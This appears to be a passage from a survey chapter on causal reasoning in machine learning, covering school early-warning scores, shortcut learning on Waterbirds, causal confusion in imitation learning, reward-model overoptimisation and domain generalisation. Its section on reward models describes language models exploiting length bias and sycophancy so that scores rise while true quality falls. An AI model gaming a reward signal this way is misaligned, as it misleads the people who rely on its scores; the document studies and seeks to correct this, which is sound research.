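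$$\tau = E[Y(\text{high}) - Y(\text{moderate}) \mid u = 0.785]$$

Among 1,888 students, labeling a student high risk instead of moderate risk raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimated gain from a moderate-risk label instead of a low-risk one was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have helped considerably or not at all.

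About two-thirds of districts looked at the scores each year, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the state didn't tell schools how to act on them or systematically record what schools did for the students who were flagged. If the warnings had no effect, schools may have ignored them or offered help that didn't work.

Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere were not much more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in which about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states adopted a warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and the share of students with low grades had not changed. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Both trials were too short to measure graduation.

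Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts. Among the 11% of students ranked most at risk, the on-time graduation rate was 61% for the first model and 68% for the second. If help raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for every student who isn't already almost certain to graduate, using either model to choose whom to help leads to the same number of extra graduates. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools or districts would also be easier to act on. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts.

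This argument depends on help being equally effective for both groups of students, which nobody has tested. In the New York experiment, the effect of reminders varied a lot with a student's chance of applying without them. Targeting schools would also miss struggling students in successful schools.

### Is an accurate ranking enough?

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue against predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict people's future outcomes and then making decisions about those people based on the predictions. They raise seven objections. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, the predicted outcome may not be the one that matters, and the training data rarely match the population in which the model is used. Social outcomes are hard to predict, and accuracy differs between groups in ways that adjusting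 the algorithm can't fix. People can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand, and some will game the system.

In *AI cannot predict the future*, Wang and colleagues identified 47 applications of predictive systems from 387 articles and reports, and studied the eight most consequential. They report at least partial evidence for every objection in every case, and conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it. Because they chose the cases for their importance, the results may not apply to more routine uses. Evidence that a system has flaws also doesn't show that the alternative is better. They acknowledge that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that bureaucratic rules are often crude and untested.

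The main defense of these systems is that many decisions need only a prediction. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues call these prediction policy problems and give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, when staff can help only some people, they need to rank them by risk but don't need to know each person's exact risk. Wisconsin's scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating, but students with higher scores did graduate more often, so the error had little effect on the overall ranking.

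Wang and colleagues answer that they have found no real problem in which the best intervention could be chosen without causal modelling. They dispute Kleinberg's main example, choosing patients for hip or knee replacement. A forecast of which patients will die within months could help, since they would have little time to benefit from surgery. But it would not show which of the remaining patients would gain most.

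The reply also fails when the people at highest risk aren't the ones who benefit most, as with the New York reminders. A ranking can also be accurate overall but put people from different groups in the wrong order. Among Wisconsin students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White students had scores of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6, so a school that worked down the list would have helped the White students first. In the pneumonia records, the ranking was accurate only as long as asthma patients kept getting intensive care.

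### What records can and cannot establish

Researchers can use records to answer questions about association without an experiment. They can find out how accurate a model is, whether a score means the same thing in different groups, and whether staff look at the score. The evidence about health costs is strong because Obermeyer and colleagues asked how ill patients with the same score were, not what would have happened to them under another policy.

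To measure a system's effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Comparing outcomes before and after its introduction isn't enough, because something else may have changed too, such as a hospital hiring more nurses that year. Comparing schools that use a system with schools that don't has a similar problem, because the two groups may already differ. In Wisconsin, the districts that used one tended to be poorer and have below-average graduation rates. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, but this helps only if the records include the important ones.

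A cut-off is more informative, but only about people near it. Wisconsin's estimates don't apply to the students at greatest risk, who were far below the cut-off. The method also needs a lot of data, because it has to estimate the trend on each side and extend both trends to the cut-off. If coin flips had been used to assign the labels to the same 1,888 students, and about 80% of them graduated, the standard error would have been about 1.8 points instead of 3.5, and a gain of 4.8 points would have ruled out zero effect.

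Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers can see a model's predictions, then comparing average patient outcomes between caregivers with and without access. Randomising caregivers instead of patients prevents doctors from applying what they learn from some patients' scores to patients in the control group. The trial measures the effect of using the model, including how doctors respond to its predictions, so it can detect harm even when the model has a high AUC.

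## Experiments on networks that learn correlated cues

Records of a deployed system rarely show which cues its predictions depend on. In the pneumonia project, researchers noticed the asthma pattern only because one program produced readable rules. In an experiment, researchers can choose which cues predict the label, train a network, and then break the correlation and measure how far accuracy falls.

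### Birds and backgrounds

The standard test is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs that researchers pasted onto pictures of land or water. A network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird, and the other 240 show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. The background is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not when conditions change.

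A program that used only the background would be right on 95% of such images and wrong on every mismatched one. Average accuracy would hide this, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the network classifies least accurately. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 98.1% but a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%.

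They also trained networks on versions of the data with weaker and stronger correlations, then tested them on the usual backgrounds and on plain grey:

| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, usual backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained without mismatched images misclassified most images in its worst group. But on a grey background it recognised birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data, so it had learned what waterbirds look like. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for an image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. If a duck adds 2 points towards "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3, the network classifies the image as "landbird".

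### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps to classify images like the training ones. In a dataset of faces where few of the blond people were men, the same method raised worst-group accuracy at recognising blond hair from 46.9% to 88.3%.

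Retraining the last layer can only use features that the network has already learned. In one test, networks had to label the vehicle in images that showed a handwritten digit above a car or a truck. When each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle in the training images, a new last layer could not reliably identify the vehicle. Retraining the last layer also did little to make networks rely on shape instead of texture. When the two conflicted, a standard network classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

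Raising accuracy on one group can also lower it on another. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) tested the method on photographs of skin lesions, in which a patch on the skin was a shortcut for "benign". Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64% to 86%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell significantly.

Some researchers had reported gains even when the retraining images seemed as unbalanced as the original ones. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) traced most of these gains to better balance among the groups, either in the retraining data or in how the method weighted them. When the balance was the same as in the original training, retraining gave no improvement. Balancing the groups works like random assignment, because it makes the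 background independent of the bird.

### Why a less accurate cue can win

In Waterbirds the bird always matches the label and the background matches it 95% of the time, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why networks use the background so much. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, give one explanation for the last layer. Among weights that fit the training data, training tends to find small ones, and a feature that varies a lot needs only a small weight to have a large effect. If λ<sub>k</sub> is the variance of feature k and v<sub>k</sub> is its weight after rescaling the feature to a variance of 1, the quantity that training keeps small is:

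$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

A cue that takes the values +5 and −5 needs a weight of 0.2 to move the score by 1, while one that takes the values +1 and −1 needs a weight of 1. The penalty is the square of the weight, so it is 0.04 for the first cue and 1 for the second.

Holstege and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,000 simulated examples in which a shortcut was right 90% of the time and varied five times as much as the true cue. The classifier relied on the shortcut and memorised random noise to fit the exceptions. Whitening the features, which means rescaling them to equal variance and removing the correlations between them, gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples. Whitening doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is, but if a shortcut fits the labels as well as the cause does, rescaling doesn't reveal which of them is the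 cause.

### Shortcuts in recent models

Ordinary training still produces image classifiers that rely on the background. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found this on the Waterbirds dataset and reported that guiding training with language increased accuracy on waterbirds over land by 66%.

Models that answer questions about images learn from far more varied data, but they also rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 kinds of misleading correlation from real images and tested 15 vision-language models on them. The best model answered 37.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The test uses questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, so this score doesn't estimate how often such models fail in ordinary use. Further training on artificial examples of some of the correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the improvement extended to kinds of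 correlation left out of that training.

Language models can learn shortcuts too. If most training questions with a certain grammatical structure are about geography, a model can learn to link that structure with geography. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models performed worse when a familiar sentence structure appeared with a different topic. The researchers did not test models that reason step by step. They also called their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they couldn't confirm what those models had been trained on.

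### Driving by the brake light

In imitation learning, a network learns to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation and then acts on its own predictions. Unlike a classifier's answers, its actions change its later inputs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network trained on dashboard video in which an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. A network trained on the same video with the dashboard hidden has less information but drives better, because it has to rely on the view of the road.

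Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames in every 200, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame afterwards, so it matches the driver 99% of the time. On the road, a car following this rule never starts to brake, because the light stays off until the car brakes. In the recordings, the light was a good sign of danger because a hazard had just made the driver brake. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard as a confounder of braking and the light.

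In tests on two control tasks and three Atari games, De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the network's input. In the games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen. The extra information lowered scores across the tasks. In Pong, networks given the number predicted the expert's moves better on new recordings but played worse.

They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the difference in distance is clearer evidence.

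To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act on any subset of its inputs. They tested it with different subsets and used the scores to work out which inputs helped. In the two control tasks, this identified the correct inputs after tens of trial runs. This information came from letting the network act and was not in the recordings alone.

This method needs inputs that correspond to separate variables, so for the Atari games the researchers first trained another network to compress each image into 30 to 50 numbers. When they deliberately mixed the variables in one control task, the average score fell from −137 to −145. The aim of causal representation learning is to find separate causal variables in raw data such as images.

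The problem remains unsolved in robotics. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving programs that stay stopped because they learned that stopped cars stay stopped, and robots that link actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. According to the paper, each failure has needed its own fix or expensive expert help while the robot acts, and nobody has shown that a fix for one failure works for another.

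### When a reward model favours length

Causal confusion can also affect the goal a system learns. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a program learned the wrong goal from people's preferences, even after many comparisons.

Developers train language models in a similar way. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that score highly. Any feature of style or format that is correlated with preferred answers can raise the score, and length is the best-studied example.

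A reward model can learn to favour longer answers for two reasons. One is that better answers tend to be longer. The other is that human raters favour longer answers disproportionately, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes. In the second case, length does cause higher ratings, and the mistake is to use ratings as a measure of quality, much as the hospital algorithm used cost as a measure of illness.

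*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates the second case. A hidden variable U, user engagement, affects both an answer's quality C and its length L. The reward model sees the length and an imperfect measure of quality, M:

$$C=U+\varepsilon_C,\qquad L=U+\varepsilon_L,\qquad M=C+\varepsilon_M$$

If U and the noise terms are independent and each has variance 1, the best linear prediction of quality is 0.6M + 0.2L. Length gets a positive weight because it provides information about quality that M lacks. Padding an answer by 10 units therefore raises its score by 2 without improving it. Leaving length out prevents this, but raises the average squared error on unpadded answers from 0.60 to 0.67, so a reward model trained only to predict preferences will use length.

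### The rise and fall of true quality

To measure how training on a reward model's score affects a language model's answers, researchers need to know the true quality of a very large number of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The researchers trained a second reward model on the gold model's preferences and optimised answers for the second model's score. The gold score rose at first and then fell. Larger language models started out better, but the gap between the two scores grew about as much as it did for smaller ones.

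*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula that earlier work had fitted to this curve:

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

R is the gain in true reward, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far training has changed the probabilities of the language model's answers. The gain peaks at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> and returns to zero at d = e<sup>α/β</sup>, which is e (about 2.7) times the distance at the peak. The formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model.

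More comparisons raise the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gain closely followed the square root of log M. If the gain is proportional to that quantity, 500 times as much data raises the gain by only about 40%. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but both curves grow slowly.

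### Causal reward models

Several recent methods try to make a reward model's score depend on what makes an answer good. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes two approaches. One weakens the link between an irrelevant feature and the score, for example by adding training examples in which the feature doesn't go with the better answer. The other edits features that should matter and trains the reward model to respond to those changes.

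A simple correction for length bias is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward model's score for each extra word. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) reports better results from adding a term to the reward model's training that discourages it from relying on length. *Bias Fitting* found that the effect of length on the score isn't linear, which helps explain why a fixed deduction per word works poorly. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal parts. In tests on mathematical answers, its scores depended much less on length than other reward models' scores did. They were also less affected by sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

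These tests mostly concern correlates the researchers had already identified. A reward model that ignores length may still have other errors that training could exploit. In the 2024 experiments on direct training, correcting for length did not stop true quality from falling under heavy optimisation and may have made the fall worse. Better scores on length-bias tests are therefore not enough to show that a causal reward model prevents overoptimisation.

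### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The shortcuts so far fail when conditions change. A network can also predict accurately in new cases without learning the mechanism that produced the data. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

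$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Only Newton's law also predicts how a planet's path would change if something doubled the mass of its star.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it further on a small number of true forces and tested it on the rest. A few examples should have been enough if it had learned Newton's mechanics, but its force predictions were poor.

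They next trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same program found Newton's law every time from the predictions of a model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities.

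The researchers found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks trained to predict moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had kept the information needed to predict the next move but lost some other details of the board.

### When networks do learn about force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure partly to how the transformer received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions, and it did this poorly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned to represent ellipses.

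To get it to represent force, they also had to limit how much of the past it could see. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately:

$$x_{t+1}\approx 2x_t-x_{t-1}+a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

Here a<sub>t</sub> is the acceleration that gravity causes. A network that sees only two positions needs to work out this acceleration, while one that sees 100 can continue the curve. Liu and colleagues trained probes to estimate physical quantities from the activations, and measured how much of each quantity's variation the probes could explain:

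| Positions visible to the network | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

The network with 100 positions predicted more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the best predictions would therefore have favoured the network that fitted an ellipse over the one that represented the force. The simulation also used the same central mass throughout, so it couldn't test whether the network had learned how force depends on mass.

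Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the original test destroyed the knowledge it was meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and applied a probe without changing the trained network. The probe's estimates correlated with the true forces at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw input. After the extra training that Vafa and colleagues had used, the network's force predictions correlated at only 0.05. All the stars in the extra training data had the same mass, and the training had weakened the network's information about speed and distance.

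This is good evidence that the original network contained information about force, though the probe's average error was about 25%. The researchers also chose which layer to probe by its results on the test systems, so the figure of 0.91 is probably somewhat too high. But Vafa and colleagues had asked whether the network would use Newton's law in a new task, which a probe does not test.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a network that forecasts positions in orbits to also predict angular momentum, which stays constant along each orbit. Its position forecasts improved, even though it did not use its angular momentum predictions to make them. Across their experiments, however, better estimates of physical quantities did not always lead to better long-range forecasts.

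Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found a similar gap in agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to choose actions. They tested three types of agent on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Some earned high rewards even though their predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. They then removed the parts of one agent trained on rewards and planned with its predictive model alone. In the versions that worked from images, performance fell sharply on two of the three tasks. This result is compatible with the theorem by Richens and colleagues that capable agents must contain information about their environment, because some of that information may be in the parts that choose and evaluate actions.

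## Whether causal features transfer better to new domains

Networks that rely on backgrounds or brake lights fail because the link between the cue and the outcome changes from one setting to another. The link between an outcome and its causes may change less. If so, a model that predicts from causes alone should keep working in a new domain, meaning a new source of data such as another hospital, state or year.

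The argument follows from the truncated factorisation formula, in which an intervention on one variable leaves every other variable's factor unchanged. If two domains, e and e′, differ only through interventions on variables other than the outcome Y, then Y depends on its direct causes in the same way in both:

$$P^{e}(y\mid pa_Y)=P^{e'}(y\mid pa_Y)$$

Suppose the barometer's owner moves to a region where pressure is low on 60% of days instead of 30%. Storms still follow 80% of low-pressure days, so a forecast based on pressure needs no change. But the chance of a storm after the needle falls rises from 66% to 75%, because a larger share of its falls now happen on low-pressure days.

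### Searching for stable relationships

Researchers can also work in the other direction by looking for causes among the relationships that stay the same. Invariant causal prediction, a method from 2016, tests every set of recorded features to see whether its relationship with the outcome is the same in all the training domains. It keeps only the features that appear in every set that passes. Under certain conditions, these are all direct causes. However, *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method often returns no features, for example when the training domains are too similar. Many different sets then pass the test, and they may have no feature in common.

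Testing every set of features is impractical when there are many, and single pixels are not meaningful causes. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method, IRM, that learns its own features. In a hypothetical example from the paper, cows stand on green pasture in 80% of cow photographs from one country and 90% from another. This difference shows that pasture is an unreliable cue, but pooling the photographs would hide it.

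Their numerical example has a cause X₁, an outcome Y and an effect X₂:

$$X_1\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+N(0,1)$$

N(0, σ²) is bell-curve noise with variance σ², which is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The best linear predictions of Y are:

| Features used | First domain (σ² = 10) | Second domain (σ² = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause only | X₁ | X₁ |
| Effect only | 0.952X₂ | 0.976X₂ |
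| Both | 0.091X₁ + 0.909X₂ | 0.048X₁ + 0.952X₂ |

Only the prediction from the cause, X₁, is the same in both domains. It also correctly predicts the effects of interventions, since raising X₁ by one unit raises Y by one unit and changing X₂ does not affect Y. Ordinary training on the pooled data would instead give most of the weight to X₂.

IRM looks for a representation Φ such that one final layer, w, is the best possible in every training domain. If R<sup>e</sup> is the average loss in domain e, the objective is:

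$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

This is hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

In this version Φ is the whole predictor, and w is a number that multiplies its output. The penalty is positive if scaling the output slightly up or down would reduce the loss in at least one domain, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For the prediction 0.97X₂, scaling down would help in the first domain and scaling up would help in the second. For X₁, neither would help in either domain, so the penalty is zero.

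Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can reject a misleading cue only if the cue is unstable across the training domains. According to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the penalty version of IRM has a guarantee only when there are more training domains than misleading features, and it can still fail if each domain has too little data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple case in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that does worse in new domains than another predictor.

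The choice of training domains can matter more than the method. In a standard test, researchers colour handwritten digits so that colour correlates with the label at +90% in one domain, +80% in another and −90% in a third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that when a domain at +70% was added, the methods tested still did far worse in their worst domain than in a typical one. Adding a domain at −80%, where the correlation is reversed, made the gap much smaller.

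### DomainBed and ordinary training

By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty algorithms for domain generalisation, which means training on several domains to do well in an unseen one. The results were hard to compare because they came from different datasets and networks. In many papers, researchers also didn't explain how they had chosen settings such as λ. If they choose the settings that work best in the test domain, that domain is no longer unseen, but choosing by accuracy in the training domains can favour a model that relies on a misleading cue.

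Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, built a test suite called DomainBed to compare algorithms fairly (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They trained 45,900 networks, using nine algorithms, seven image datasets and three rules for choosing settings. Ordinary training on the pooled data matched or beat the best published average on the four datasets where they made this comparison. On PACS, which consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7% accuracy in unseen domains, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method.

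Part of that improvement probably came from a larger network, since most earlier work on PACS had used a smaller one. But the specialised methods in DomainBed used the same networks and amount of tuning as ordinary training, and none consistently outperformed it.

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was still true five years later. The methods that do beat ordinary training by a large margin combine several networks or average a network's weights over the course of training. Vuong and colleagues suggest that methods that enforce invariance can discard information about the true causes, because a few training domains aren't enough to tell which information is safe to drop. Combining networks tends to preserve the information about those causes.

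### Causal features in sixteen prediction tasks

Image experiments can't easily compare causes with correlates, because nobody has a list of the causal variables in a photograph. Tables of personal data have named columns, which researchers can sort into causes and correlates using existing knowledge. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) does this for 16 tasks in areas such as health, employment and education.

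In the study, a feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The larger set of arguably causal features also included those that plausibly affect the outcome. For a diabetes diagnosis, the causal features include education and former smoking. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure and health insurance are anti-causal, meaning effects of the outcome, because diabetes damages blood vessels and gives people a reason to get insured.

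Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, the models that used all the features had the best accuracy in both the training domain and the new domain, within the margin of error. The drop in accuracy between domains was significantly larger for causal features in seven tasks. It was smaller in only one, where the model with causal features gave every patient the same prediction.

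In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and four related methods did no better than ordinary models with the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks.

Some of the causal models' poor results may come from the strict definition. A set of causes of diabetes that leaves out obesity is missing important information, and in seven tasks the models with causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, repeated the comparison on eight of the datasets. For XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the average accuracies were:

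| Features | Training domain | New domain | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 |

Most of the improvement came from adding the arguably causal features. A simple neural network did slightly better in new domains with those features than with the full set, at 73.8% against 73.3%. The arguably causal set and the full set are nearly identical in some tasks, such as predicting sepsis, where 39 of the 40 features are arguably causal. The evidence that leaving out uncertain causes hurts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that adding clearly non-causal features helps.

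### How large a shift has to be

These results don't contradict the theory, which concerns the worst case. If Q stands for any domain that interventions on the features could produce, the theory guarantees that the predictor based on causes satisfies:

$$E_{\text{test}}[\ell(Y,f_{\text{causal}}(X))]\ \le\ \min_f\,\sup_Q\,E_Q[\ell(Y,f(X))]$$

The causal predictor's loss in the new domain is no greater than the smallest worst-case loss that any predictor could achieve. Another predictor can still do much better in the domains that people encounter in practice.

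In Arjovsky and colleagues' example with σ² = 10, predicting from the cause alone gives an average squared error of 10, while using both features gives 0.91. The two-feature predictor gets worse if a new domain makes X₂ noisier, but the cause-only predictor is better only once the variance of that noise rises from 1 to above 12. A domain that sets X₂ to a million would make the two-feature predictor useless.

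In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, the causal feature transfers much better than the correlate. The label depends on shape, and colour agrees with the label 98% of the time in training but only 2% of the time in the test. A model trained in the ordinary way reaches about 99% accuracy in training and 14% in the test, while a predictor that uses only shape stays near 85%. But if the agreement had fallen only to 90%, a predictor that used only colour would have been 90% accurate in the test, still better than the one that used shape.

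The shifts in Nastl and Hardt's data, such as moving from one group of states to another, seem to have been closer to the mild case. Nastl and Hardt point out that some shifts don't change the best predictor. If two states contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and each kind has the same chance of the outcome in both, the best prediction for each kind of person is the same in both states. The theorem linking robustness to causal models is compatible with this because it concerns agents that cope with every intervention, including extreme ones.

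The theory also assumes that the mechanism producing the outcome stays the same across domains. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists rarely expect this. Smaller classes appear to have improved learning in Tennessee but helped much less in California. Cartwright has likewise argued that causal regularities often hold in fewer settings than people assume.

### Correlates as clues to unrecorded causes

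The guarantee fails as well if an important cause is missing from the data. Suppose an hour of study always adds one mark, but schools differ in how hard their exams are, which nobody records. Harder exams make students study more and still get lower marks:

| School | Average hours | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 10 | 70 |
| B (training) | 20 | 60 |
| C (new) | 30 | 50 |

Studying longer raises marks, but a line fitted to the pooled students of schools A and B has a slope of −0.72 if the standard deviation of study time within each school is two hours. The slope is negative because exam difficulty is a confounder whose distribution differs between the schools. Reddy and colleagues built a similar simulation and found that IRM and two other methods designed for new domains learned the wrong direction, as ordinary regression did.

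Giving the model information about the hidden cause can correct this. Here the school's average study time is enough because, apart from individual variation, each mark equals the student's hours plus 80, minus twice the school's average. The average does not affect anyone's mark, but it indicates how hard the exams are. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation, a model given similar summaries of each domain learned the right direction, and adding a separate correlate of the hidden cause improved predictions further.

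They explain the benefit with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If φ is the model's representation, Ŷ its prediction and E the domain, then:

$$I(Y;\hat Y)=I(\phi;Y\mid E)-I(\phi;Y\mid\hat Y)+\tfrac12\big[I(\phi;E)-I(\phi;E\mid Y)+I(Y;E)-I(Y;E\mid\phi)\big]$$

The first term, conditional informativeness, is how much the representation reveals about the outcome within a domain. The second is the useful information that the prediction leaves out. The bracket covers differences between domains, including concept shift, I(Y; E | φ), which is how much the domain adds to what the representation already reveals about the outcome. Reddy and colleagues prove that adding correlates of a hidden cause raises conditional informativeness and reduces concept shift, as long as the representation loses no information.

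They also argue that the bracket is zero when a hidden confounder shifts, and that a model should therefore learn separate relationships for each domain, but the bracket isn't zero in general. Suppose nearly everyone in one state is poor and gets food stamps, while nearly everyone in another is rich and doesn't. Income is then of little use for predicting who gets food stamps within either state, but it predicts this almost perfectly across the two, so nearly all the predictive information is in the bracket. In many of their experiments, however, the bracket was close to zero.

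The explanation was tested on real data by moving from smaller to larger sets of features and measuring sign consistency, the share of comparisons in which a term changed in the helpful direction as accuracy improved. For XGBoost, sign consistency was 0.89 for both conditional informativeness and concept shift. This fits the explanation, but some of the measurements are doubtful. For seven of the eight datasets, the estimated concept shift in the original features is about 2, but the true value can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome.

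In *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) give a related reason why methods like XGBoost do well on tabular data. They argue that these methods implicitly divide the data into groups that behave like domains with different hidden causes, then predict well within each group.

### When a correlate misleads

*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) observes that machine learning papers usually call a correlation spurious if it fails on test data. A non-causal correlation need not be spurious in this sense. For example, a symptom doesn't cause a disease, but it can be a reliable sign of it in every domain.

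Whether a correlate transfers to a new domain depends on whether the process that produces it stays the same. Kostin and colleagues consider predicting skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone. If skin tone changes how one symptom appears, a model that relies on that symptom may fail. Another symptom may be unaffected, and ignoring it would make the predictions worse for no benefit. Data from the original population can't show which symptoms are safe to use.

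A small number of labelled cases from the new population can help to decide. For linear models, Kostin and colleagues show that choosing the best of M candidates takes a number of new cases of roughly:

$$n\gtrsim\frac{\log M}{\Delta}$$

Δ is the gap in expected error between the best candidate and the others. With far fewer cases, no algorithm can reliably benefit from having the candidates. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when conditions change a lot.

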